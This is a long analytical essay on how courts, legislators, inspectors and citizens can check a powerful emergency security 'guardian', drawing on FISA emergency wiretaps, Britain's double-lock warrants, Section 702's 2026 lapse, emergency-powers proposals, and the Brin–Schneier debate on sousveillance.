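*Prior authorization* means that an independent body approves an action before the guardian takes it. In Japan, for example, a commission decides whether the security agency may watch a group. In *later review*, an independent body examines what the guardian did and can impose consequences for misuse. Lawsuits over the Japanese agency's past actions are one form of this.

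Later review uses up no warning time, so it seems to answer the claim that speed defeats checks. A guardian with an hour to act can use the whole hour and explain itself next week. By then the harm has already happened, so later review protects people only if expecting it changes how officials behave, or if the reviewer can remedy the harm.

### When later review can work

Governments face the same choice with dangerous businesses. They can make a factory follow safety rules, or let it run as it likes and make it pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the factory could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

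Suppose an accident would do $1 million of harm, but victims manage to sue only half the time. The factory expects to pay $500,000, so it takes too little care. A court could correct this by doubling the damages, but only if the factory has $2 million to pay. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that neither liability nor safety regulation is always better, because regulators lack information and lawsuits don't always succeed. Using both is generally best.

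This reasoning suggests two conditions for relying on later review of a guardian. Somebody must be able to undo the harm or compensate for it, and somebody must be able to find the responsible official and punish them. The reviewer must also survive the guardian's act with its powers intact, a condition Shavell had no reason to consider for factories but which matters here because a guardian might be able to arrest judges.

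| Action | Can anyone undo it or compensate for it? | Can outsiders find and punish the responsible official? | Could it disable the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | Mostly, but officers can't forget what they read | Usually, because people see it happen | Yes, if officers raid a court or seize its files |
| Detention | Partly, because nobody can give back lost time | Yes, unless the guardian holds people secretly | Yes, if it detains judges or legislators |
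| Lethal strike | No, although relatives can receive money | Often not, if the evidence is secret and the witnesses are dead | Yes, if the guardian uses it against overseers |
| Shutting a facility | Usually, if the state pays for lost business | Yes, because the owner knows at once and can sue | Rarely, unless the facility is something like a broadcaster |

Review afterwards suits a shutdown best and a lethal strike worst, though closing a hospital or a power station could also kill people. Detention falls in between, and its harm grows every day, so the review has to come quickly. Reviewers can be in danger even in democracies. In September 1861, Lincoln's administration arrested enough Maryland legislators to stop the state legislature from meeting.

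Compensation also disciplines a guardian less than it disciplines a factory, because taxpayers usually pay it. After the Basingstoke fire, for example, the county was liable for the damage. An official who doesn't pay will take later review seriously only if it can end in dismissal or prosecution.

Shavell's point about knowledge favors later review. Posner and Vermeule want judges to defer to the executive because it knows more during an emergency. But judges can know much more after a raid, when everyone has seen what was in the building. This supports postponing the court's judgment rather than abandoning it. Judges still have to avoid hindsight bias, since a raid can be reasonable even if it finds nothing.

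### American wiretaps: up to seven days without an order

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a judge normally has to approve a national-security wiretap in advance. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Getting approval takes time. The court's rules require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a hearing, according to an April letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

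A separate procedure covers emergencies. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* sets it out as follows:

1. The Attorney General determines that there isn't time to get an order and that the facts would justify one.
2. The Attorney General or a deputy tells a judge about the decision when making it, and the surveillance can begin.
3. The government applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at the latest.
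4. Without an order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.
5. If no judge ever approves, the government can't use the information in any official proceeding. It also can't use what it learned about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

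The default is well chosen, because if the court does nothing, the surveillance ends. The exception for threats to life is also hard to oppose, since nobody would want the FBI to ignore a planned pathogen release because a judge found fault with the application. But a guardian against catastrophe could claim that almost everything it learns indicates a threat to life. The Attorney General who starts the surveillance also decides whether the exception applies and assesses whether the government has followed the rules on using the information.

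The original 1978 law, in the U.S. Statutes at Large, set the deadline at 24 hours. It was 72 hours by early 2003, according to *Ashcroft Accelerates Use of Domestic Spy Warrants*, an Associated Press story in Government Technology, and is now seven days. Officials also use the procedure much more readily after an attack. Attorney General John Ashcroft said he had authorized more than 170 emergency searches since September 11, compared with 47 by other attorneys general in the previous 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*.

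This increase might be a reasonable response to a real emergency. The best test would be how many of those 170 cases the court later rejected. The U.S. Code requires the government to report both emergency uses and the court's later decisions to congressional committees. The Justice Department's letter about 2025 gives neither figure.

### The British double lock

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance powers. A minister must first decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The government calls this the "double lock" (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025). For some police warrants, a chief officer takes the minister's place.

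In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant alone but must inform a commissioner. Under *Lawful interception of communications*, the part of the law that covers phone taps, the commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and nobody can renew it.

Because the limit is three working days, a warrant that a minister issues on a Friday can run until the following Wednesday, and one issued on the Thursday before Easter can run for a week. During the pandemic, temporary regulations extended the limit to nine working days. An emergency that disrupts the courts can therefore weaken the check when the guardian is likely to be busiest.

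Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, if the commissioner refuses to approve an urgent warrant, officers must stop as soon as they reasonably can. The commissioner may also order them to destroy what they collected or restrict how they use it. But the refusal doesn't make their earlier actions unlawful. The British procedure is therefore good at reversing bad decisions but gives ministers little reason to fear making them. Shavell's analysis suggests that ministers will issue too many urgent warrants unless they have some other reason to be careful, such as fear of embarrassment.

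Urgent warrants offer a faster route and are fairly common, but most British surveillance still goes through prior authorization. In 2024, 264 of 3,058 warrants to intercept communications were urgent, or about 9 percent, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). For warrants to hack devices, which the law calls equipment interference, the figure was 565 of 3,028, or about 19 percent.

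The commissioners' independence is limited in practice because the government funds them. The Home Secretary, who signs many of the warrants, also sets their budget, and cut it by about 4 percent for 2025–26. IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. A guardian's allies could therefore weaken a reviewer by leaving it with too few staff to look closely.

### How often reviewers refuse

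Reviewers in both countries refuse very few requests:

| Reviewer and year | Requests | Refused in full | Changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance court, 2025 | 257 | 3 (1.2%) | 97 (38%) |
| British commissioners, interception, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 (0.03%) | Not published |
| British commissioners, hacking, 2024 | 3,036 | 8 (0.3%) | Not published |
| IPCO staff, phone and internet records, 2024 | 320,539 | 65 (0.02%) | 29,129 (9%) |

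The American figures depend heavily on whether one counts proposed or final applications. The table counts proposed applications, which the government often revises or withdraws after hearing the court's concerns. The court changed or partly denied more than a third of these. Counting only final applications makes the court look almost entirely passive, because it approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified eight.

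Critics have long called the FISA court a rubber stamp. In Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, James Boasberg, who served on the court, replies that judges ask questions such as how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, uses a computer. He says the court requires the government to change about 20 percent of applications. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court fully denied 26 applications in 2017, compared with 21 full or partial rejections in roughly the previous 40 years. Some of that increase probably comes from counting proposed applications instead of final ones.

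A low refusal rate can mean that the applications are good or that the check is weak. Suppose an agency drafts 1,000 applications, of which 100 are unjustified. If it knows the judge is strict, it drops most of those 100 before filing, but if the judge is lax, it files all 1,000.

| | Strict judge | Lax judge |
|---|---|---|
| Applications filed | 905 | 1,000 |
| Unjustified applications filed | 5 | 100 |
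| Applications refused | 5 | 5 |
| Refusal rate | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Unjustified wiretaps that go ahead | 0 | 95 |

The refusal rates are almost the same, but the strict judge prevents all 100 unjustified wiretaps and the lax judge prevents five. The number of applications that reviewers send back is more informative, because it shows somebody is reading them. The most common reason IPCO's staff returned requests for phone and internet records was that the applicant hadn't shown the data was necessary. In 2024 the British commissioners asked for clarification in 93 cases and refused 13, across all the powers they review.

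Even a careful judge can miss what an application leaves out, because the judge hears only from the government. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. Finding the mistakes required comparing the applications with the FBI's files, so prior authorization works better when somebody also audits approved cases afterwards. Overseers could also test the reviewers by submitting deliberately flawed applications and counting how many they catch.

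### Investigating a killing afterwards

Israel's policy of killing suspected militants, mostly in Gaza and the West Bank, directly raised the problem of irreversible action. Two human rights groups asked the Supreme Court to ban the policy. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch (2006) ruled that the legality of each strike depends on its facts, so they neither banned the policy nor approved it in general.

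The military has to examine each case before a strike. It needs strong evidence that the target is taking a direct part in hostilities, it must not kill someone it could reasonably arrest, and the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the strike, an independent investigation must establish what happened and whether the military identified the right person. The court can then review the findings. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians.

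No outsider has to approve the strike in advance, so the protection comes mainly from officers expecting an investigation. That protection can be weak, as an earlier strike shows. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza, killing Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. The government appointed a commission of inquiry in 2008. In 2011 the commission concluded that the harm to civilians was disproportionate but unintended, and it recommended no prosecutions.

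That conclusion may have been fair, but an officer deciding on the next strike could reasonably expect a review to take years and lead to no punishment. The requirement to arrest people when possible seems more useful, because it steers officers toward an action that a court can reverse.

### Breaking the law openly

The legal scholar Oren Gross would rather not write emergency powers into law. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he argues that when legislators or judges stretch the law to cover an emergency, the change tends to outlast the emergency. He would keep the prohibition in place and let officials break it if they think a catastrophe leaves no alternative. They would then have to admit openly what they did and let the public judge it.

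The public can ratify the act in several ways. Voters can re-elect the official, legislators can pass a law protecting the official from lawsuits, or a jury can refuse to convict. If people aren't persuaded, the official may lose office, pay damages or go to prison. Lincoln came close to this model when he suspended habeas corpus and explained himself to Congress, although he also argued that he had acted legally. In 1863 Congress authorized him to suspend it and gave officers who had followed his orders a defense against lawsuits.

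The risk of prison screens out some bad reasons for acting. It will probably deter someone who only wants to avoid paperwork, but probably not someone who sincerely believes a city is about to be destroyed, even if that belief is wrong.

Critics object that a frightened majority will forgive almost anything that officials do to an unpopular minority. Gross can reply that officials have to act before they know what the public will think, and that the public may be calmer by the time it decides. This reply is fairly convincing for a single dramatic act, such as shutting down a laboratory, but much less so for a secret program. Gross's proposal relies on the honesty of the officials it is supposed to control, and the FBI agents who ran COINTELPRO broke the law for years without telling the public, so the public had nothing to ratify or reject.

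### Emergency powers that get harder to renew

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, takes the opposite approach in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He proposes written emergency powers that are easy to start but increasingly hard to extend. After an attack, the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. In a legislature of 100 members, 41 could block the second extension, 31 the third, and 21 any extension after that.

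But very large majorities are easy to find when people are frightened. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the state of emergency, so Ackerman's rule would not have stopped that first extension. Parliament kept renewing the state of emergency for nearly two years, then moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

A defender of the rule can reply that it matters more as fear fades, because organizing a fifth of the legislature is much easier than organizing half. Ackerman would also give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee emergency powers, so the people with a reason to object would have the information they need. This reply seems right as long as the constitution stops a simple majority from enacting the same powers permanently.

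The rule fits a guardian's temporary powers better than its permanent ones. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5 percent a year, a guardian that lapses after a few quiet months will usually be switched off when the attack comes. Detention without charge could expire on Ackerman's schedule, while laboratory inspections continued under ordinary law. Even ordinary deadlines sometimes end a power. Section 702, an American law for collecting foreigners' communications, lapsed in June 2026 because Congress hadn't renewed it, and remained lapsed in mid-July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026).

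### Twelve hours' warning

Suppose a guardian learns at noon on Monday that three people plan to release a pathogen from a laboratory at midnight. Officers need four hours to reach and seal the building, so the guardian has eight hours to decide. If a court takes 48 hours to approve a raid, the approval will come at noon on Wednesday, 36 hours after the release. Prior authorization fails completely here, unlike in the Aum case, where the police had months.

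A provisional rule would let the guardian act first. The guardian tells the court at noon on Monday, and by 4 p.m. it has sealed the laboratory and detained the three people. If the court hasn't approved by 4 p.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later, the officers must release them and reopen the building. The court takes the same 48 hours and rules at noon on Wednesday, 28 hours before the deadline.

The automatic reversal matters because somebody may delay or intimidate the court. If the detention continued until the court objected, the guardian would benefit from every delay. With automatic reversal, the guardian has to make its case in time.

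Suppose the guardian receives 100 such warnings over several decades, and ten of them are real. If it had to wait 48 hours for approval, all ten attacks would go ahead. If it could act provisionally, it could stop all ten, but 90 innocent groups would lose up to three days. Many people would accept that, especially if the state compensated those groups.

If the guardian used a missile each time, it would also stop all ten attacks, but it would kill the 90 innocent groups. The court could still rule on Wednesday that a strike was a mistake, but it couldn't undo the deaths. The rule might even make strikes more attractive to the guardian, because killing suspects prevents them from testifying and keeps the court from freeing them and embarrassing the guardian.

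Some actions that look reversible have permanent effects. Detaining an opposition candidate for 72 hours just before a vote can decide the election. Officers who copy a newspaper's files will still know its sources after they delete the copies. A guardian could also release people and detain them again the next day, so the rule would need something like the British ban on renewing a refused urgent warrant.

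The reversal can be dangerous too. If laboratory tests take five days, the court may not have enough evidence by Thursday, and real plotters would get their building back. Officers could reduce this risk by keeping any suspicious samples and watching the suspects after their release. The law could also let the court extend the seal on the laboratory without extending the detention, since keeping a building closed does much less harm than keeping a person in a cell.

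For an irreversible act, it would be better to speed up the approval than to postpone it. The eight hours available in this example are plenty of time to phone a judge on night duty, or several officials if the law requires more than one to agree. The judge would hear only the guardian's side and might approve most requests, but could at least ask why a missile is needed when officers can reach the building in four hours.

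## Secrecy, and who can check what they may not discuss

A judge whom the guardian phones at night hears only one side and usually can't discuss the case with anyone afterwards. In the dilemma, secrecy is one of the reasons checks fail. One answer is to tell a few trusted people the secrets and have them check the guardian on everyone else's behalf. The United States has tried this with its intelligence agencies since the 1970s.

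### What secrecy protects and what it hides

A guardian has good reasons to protect its sources, its methods and any dangerous knowledge it comes across. But secrecy can hide a program that doesn't work, an operation that went wrong, or an official who spies on a rival.

| Information | How publishing it could help a plotter | What keeping it secret could hide |
|---|---|---|
| An informant's name | The plotter could avoid or kill the informant | An informant who invents evidence |
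| The purchases that trigger an alert | The plotter could buy something else | An alert that flags almost only innocent people |
| How to make a pathogen | The plotter could follow the instructions | An accident at a government laboratory |
| The rules on whom the guardian may watch | Usually very little | Powers that the legislature never meant to grant |
| Yearly totals of searches and errors | Very little | Failure or widespread abuse |

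A guardian therefore has a weak case for hiding its rules and totals, even if everything else must stay secret.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) classifies secrets by who knows that they exist. A secret is *deep* if a small group of similar officials hides both the information and the fact that they are hiding it. It is *shallow* if the public knows that the secret exists but not what it is. For example, the public knows that the CIA has informants abroad, but not who they are. Real secrets fall along a range, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

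People can check a shallow secret, one they know exists, without learning it. A legislator can ask for a closed briefing, a newspaper can sue for documents, and voters can decide that they don't want that kind of program. Nobody can do this about a program they have never heard of. According to Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), Pozen's remedy is for governments to disclose in general terms that their secrets exist. *Secret Law* (2018) similarly proposes that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret legal rules.

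The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can also hide illegal conduct. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law that Congress had passed in public, because the people suing couldn't prove that the government would intercept their calls.

Admitting a secret exists may also be dangerous in the cases that matter most. A guardian that announced it was looking for a new kind of weapon might give people the idea of building one. But it could still publish how many people it had searched or detained.

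### Insiders who check secret work

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can read classified reports, question officials in closed hearings and cut off funding. Inspectors general audit agencies from within, but a president can fire them, and President Trump fired more than a dozen across the government in January 2025. The FISA court can appoint security-cleared advocates to raise privacy arguments the government might leave out. Since 2024 it has had to hear from at least one advocate each year when it reviews the government's largest foreign surveillance program. Employees who see wrongdoing can report it to an inspector general or a committee.

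Most of these insiders depend on the guardian for information. The FISA court monitors how agencies carry out its orders largely through the government's own notices and reports, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Employees do see the work directly, but each sees only part of it.

Direct access to the files helps inspectors a great deal. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 searches in a year and 200 of them are improper. An inspector who picks 300 at random will find about six improper ones on average, and will almost certainly find at least one. But if there are only five improper searches, all aimed at one senator, the same sample has a 14 percent chance of including any of them. Random audits catch sloppiness much better than targeted abuse. To catch targeted abuse, someone has to review every search about a politician, journalist or judge, and the log of searches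 has to be complete.

Insiders who learn the truth may not be able to act on it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2011 he warned the Senate that people would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. In March 2013 he asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, in an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly." Wyden knew this was wrong but didn't say so publicly. The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the Senate, but the Senate could have disciplined him for revealing a secret.

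### The telephone records

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that revealed the program. The NSA had been collecting the numbers, times and lengths of most Americans' calls, but not what people said. Since 2006 it had done so under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation. More than a dozen FISA court judges had approved the program, but the court didn't write an opinion explaining why the law allowed it until after the leak.

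The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can read classified files, then investigated. Analysts could trace contacts up to three steps from a suspicious number. The board calculated that if everyone had 75 contacts, a single search could reach more than 420,000 numbers.

The board examined about a dozen cases that the agencies had offered as successes. In its January 2014 report, it said it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who wasn't planning an attack. The board also found the program illegal, as PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2026) notes, though two of the five members disagreed. A federal appeals court agreed with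 the majority in 2015, and Congress ended the program that year.

This was kept secret from the public. Judges and legislators knew about it, but that didn't stop it. As with COINTELPRO, the correction began when somebody broke the law to expose it.

### How investigators discover plots

President Obama had said that NSA surveillance averted at least 50 threats, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. The think tank New America tested such claims using public evidence. Its January 2014 report, *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, by Cahall, Bergen and Schneider, used court records and news coverage to work out what had started the investigations of 225 people accused of terrorism in the United States after September 11. All of them were linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups.

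The phone records played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8 percent of the cases (four people). Section 702, a separate program aimed at foreigners abroad, played a role in 4.4 percent, and NSA surveillance under an unidentified authority in 1.3 percent. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other traditional methods started most of the investigations.

*Building on Clues* (2010), by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examined a similar question for 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, again using public sources. More than 80 percent of the foiled plots came to light because police officers or members of the public noticed something.

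Both studies show that ordinary police work and public cooperation find most known plots. The studies are weaker evidence about secret surveillance, because an agency may disrupt a plot abroad without any trial or news story. New America couldn't tell what had prompted the investigation in more than a quarter of its cases. Lawfare, a national-security law site, published a critique calling the study "fatally flawed." Both studies also concentrate on the first clue, and surveillance might matter more later, when investigators look for a suspect's accomplices.

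The oversight board's findings are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because its members could see the secret successes. The board also didn't reject every program it examined. Its 2014 report on Section 702 described about 30 cases in which that program first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. Some of these plots were abroad, so the number isn't directly comparable with New America's ten cases. But it suggests public records miss real successes.

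### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners reasonably believed to be abroad. The FISA court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures once a year, and analysts then choose the targets. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, compared with 606 under the parts of FISA that require a judge to find probable cause.

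The program also collects Americans' messages to and from these targets. FBI agents can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

Officials say the program is indispensable. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing included its information, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the oversight board PCLOB. The CIA's director credited the program with 70 percent of the agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. The briefing figure measures how often analysts use the information, but not how often it changes what happens. An intercepted email, for example, may only confirm what an informant already said.

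The staff's examples are more persuasive. Section 702 data helped police in Europe arrest people planning an ISIS-inspired attack on a concert. In 2023 the FBI disrupted a possible attack on American infrastructure less than a month after identifying the suspect and searching the data for him. But the agencies supplied many of these examples themselves, and outsiders can't see what other information investigators had.

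The FBI has admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A court opinion released in 2023 also described a search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI mostly blamed agents' misunderstanding of the rules. If that is right, many of these searches were mistakes rather than abuse, but an agent who meant harm could use the same access. Justice Department reviewers found many of the violations, so insiders did detect misuse, though the public learned of much of it years later.

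Congress tightened the rules in April 2024. FBI agents must now write down a reason and get approval before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also sets escalating penalties for violations. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Much of the fall came before the new law, after the FBI had begun changing its own procedures. The fact sheet reports 98.9 percent compliance. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the totals don't show whether agents had good reason to make them.

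The board's staff worry that the checks now discourage useful searches, because agents may be tired of audits or afraid of punishment for a mistake. That would be a drawback of oversight, but the staff's public report doesn't identify an attack that the FBI missed for this reason.

Privacy groups want a court to approve searches for Americans' communications. By ODNI's count, the FISA court issued 278 orders in 2025 under the parts of the law that require probable cause. Reviewing all 7,413 searches would add almost 27 times as many decisions. A rule that covered only some searches, with an exception for emergencies, would need far fewer extra judges. For instance, a court would have little reason to review a search that a hacking victim had agreed to.

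### An oversight board with one member

The oversight board has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. In early 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Two of the Democrats sued, and in November 2026 *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging judges to protect the board.

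The staff report on Section 702, released in April 2026 without a vote by a full board, concluded that the country is safer with the program. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called the report's conclusions a strong case for renewal. Critics from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nextgov/FCW that the board was no longer independent.

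The critics are right about independence, but the report could still be right about the program's value, since full boards also found it valuable in 2014 and 2023. The loss is clearer on warrants. In 2023 a three-member majority recommended that the FISA court approve searches for information about Americans. Williams was one of two dissenters, so removing the majority left in charge a member who had opposed the board's main proposal for a stronger check.

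### The vote in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress extended it to June 12. In early June, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist from a housing agency, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Even the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI" (McDaniel, 2026, NPR). Seven Republicans joined Democrats to block an extension in the Senate (CBS News, 2026, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*). A short extension then failed in the House, and the law lapsed.

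Most legislators couldn't judge the secret evidence themselves, but they could refuse to renew the program if they didn't trust the person who would run the agencies. They had that choice because they knew the program existed and its legal authority had an end date. Nobody could have voted on the telephone program in that way while it was a deep secret.

Despite the refusal, the government can keep collecting under a one-year court approval from March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Sledge gives the last day as March 17, 2027. Two senior senators asked the government to publish the court's order, but it was still secret in December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Two Republican committee chairs had asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary,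 to fill the gap. An expiry date restrains a guardian less if the executive can replace a lapsed law with its own order.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. Some legislators wanted to add it to the annual defense bill, and more than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Congress had not decided by November 18.

### What evidence could settle it

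Defenders of secret surveillance say that its best successes must stay secret, and that past plots reveal little about rarer and worse ones. The first point is a good reason to give outsiders access to the secrets rather than take the agencies' word for it. Cleared reviewers could pick cases at random instead of accepting examples the agencies choose. For each case, they could ask whether a tip or a search with a warrant would have produced the same information in time. They could then publish the totals without describing any case.

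The point about rare plots is stronger. A program that made no difference in 200 known plots could still make a difference in up to about 1.5 percent of plots of that kind. That might not justify collecting everyone's phone records to stop ordinary bombings, but it could if one of those plots might kill a billion people. A plot with engineered pathogens may also be so unlike a bombing that the old rate doesn't apply. The program might help more often, because a microbiologist who works alone gives informants nothing to report, or less often, because someone working alone sends few messages to intercept.

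Exercises with pretend plotters could provide some evidence about attacks that have never happened, if the overseers design the exercises and see all the results. Reviewers could also use the large drop in FBI searches as a test. For every attack or late discovery since 2022, they could check whether the collection already held a clue that an agent would have found under the old rules.

The lapse of Section 702 could also help show how valuable the program is. The two committee chairs asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose and other ways of collecting intelligence on them. An independent review of that list would be better evidence of the program's value than its share of the President's briefing.

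## Citizens watching officials: sousveillance and the transparent society

Judges, inspectors and cleared legislators can check a secret agency only as far as the government gives them access. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and science fiction writer David Brin proposed that everyone should be able to watch officials, without needing a clearance.

### Two cities

The book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two future cities with tiny cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one city, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, homes stay private, but anyone can use a wristwatch to view any camera, including those at police headquarters and in the room where officers monitor everyone else. An officer there arrests a teenage shoplifter very politely, because any number of people may be watching.

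Brin thinks these are the only two options because it is "far too late" to keep cameras and databases out. He argues that privacy laws would restrain ordinary people, while the rich, the police and the technically skilled would keep watching with devices that are harder to spot.

He also argues that openness protects privacy. People in a restaurant seldom stare at other diners, because someone would catch them. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, a snoop could poke a hole in one and stare unseen. But the fear of being caught deters diners because they are roughly equals, and a secret policeman may not care who catches him staring.

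### Wearing a camera into a shop

In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) gave that name to people watching the officials who watch them. The word comes from the French for "below" and "to watch." They use "coveillance" for equals watching each other. (This is the engineer Steve Mann, not the sociologist Michael Mann.)

In 2001, Mann and his students staged five performances in the shopping district of a large Canadian city, wearing cameras and screens or projectors that showed people their own pictures. Passers-by rarely minded, but shop staff and guards often did, especially in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewelry stores. Some employees had told earlier visitors, who carried hidden cameras, that the dark domes on the ceiling were temperature sensors or light fixtures.

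The objections mostly stopped when the wearer seemed to have no choice. One tactic was to complain loudly into a headset, to an imaginary boss, that people didn't like having their pictures taken. Mann and colleagues had expected guards to object to the challenge to their authority more than to the camera. The reactions fit that expectation, but this was street theater with no control group, and the paper gives no counts. Shop guards also have far less power than police. If the pattern carries over to a guardian's officers, they would tolerate an observer sent by an institution more readily than a citizen with a phone.

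### Equal information and unequal power

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Schneier (2008) objects that mutual disclosure doesn't help people who start with less power. An officer who sees your identification can search police databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list, but you can do nothing comparable after seeing the officer's. Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them.

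He gives no figures, but it is easy to invent some. Suppose information is worth its face value to a citizen and its square to an officer:

| Who can see whom | Worth to citizen | Worth to officer | Officer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the officer sees 10 units | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both see 10 units | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Both see 20 units | 20 | 400 | 380 |
| Only the citizen sees 10 units | 10 | 0 | −10 |

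Watching the officer in return helps the citizen a little. But if the amount of watching also doubles, the officer ends up with a much larger advantage over the citizen than before.

Schneier wants the arrangement in the bottom row, with cameras on police and on lawmakers when they meet lobbyists, but no mass surveillance of the public. His example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later swore that no questioning had taken place. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

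Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that free societies already deal with unequal power by setting powerful groups against each other. Citizens can also pool their influence in campaign groups. This raises their exponent in the invented example, where a group as powerful as the officer would have no disadvantage. Brin also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to need watching. He expects the powerful to write that rule and exploit its exceptions, and he challenged Schneier to name one time in history when elites let anyone stop them from watching others.

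Brin's argument, then, runs as follows:

1. Powerful people will watch everyone else, whatever the law says.
2. Citizens who can see misconduct can act together to get it punished.
3. So citizens are better off if everyone can watch everyone than if only the powerful can watch.

Schneier's is:

1. The same information gives more power to people who already have more.
2. So making everyone visible increases officials' advantage.
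3. The law can expose officials while limiting what they see of everyone else, and should do so.

Both want the public to watch officials, but they disagree about whether law can stop officials from watching the public. If it can, Schneier's arrangement is better. Otherwise, the only choice is between the two cities.

The American record supports Schneier more than Brin. FBI searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell sharply after 2022 as the rules tightened, so a limit can be useful without blinding officials. But the NSA collected Americans' phone records for years under a reading of the law that the public had never seen.

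Brin's doubts about law also count against his own proposal, because officials who can evade a ban on watching citizens could presumably evade a requirement to let citizens watch them. Boing Boing (2008) made this point using the example of Britain's tax authority, which had a separate high-security online filing system for the very rich, and asked why they wouldn't also get their own disclosure system. Citizens can film an arrest on the street without official help, but they can't see into the police control room unless somebody lets them.

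### Police with cameras

Body cameras provide the best evidence on whether being recorded makes officials behave better. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without. They followed each police district for at least seven months. Officers with cameras reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year than officers without them, with a margin of error of about 170 either way. The cameras therefore had no detectable effect on use of force, and they had none on the number of complaints.

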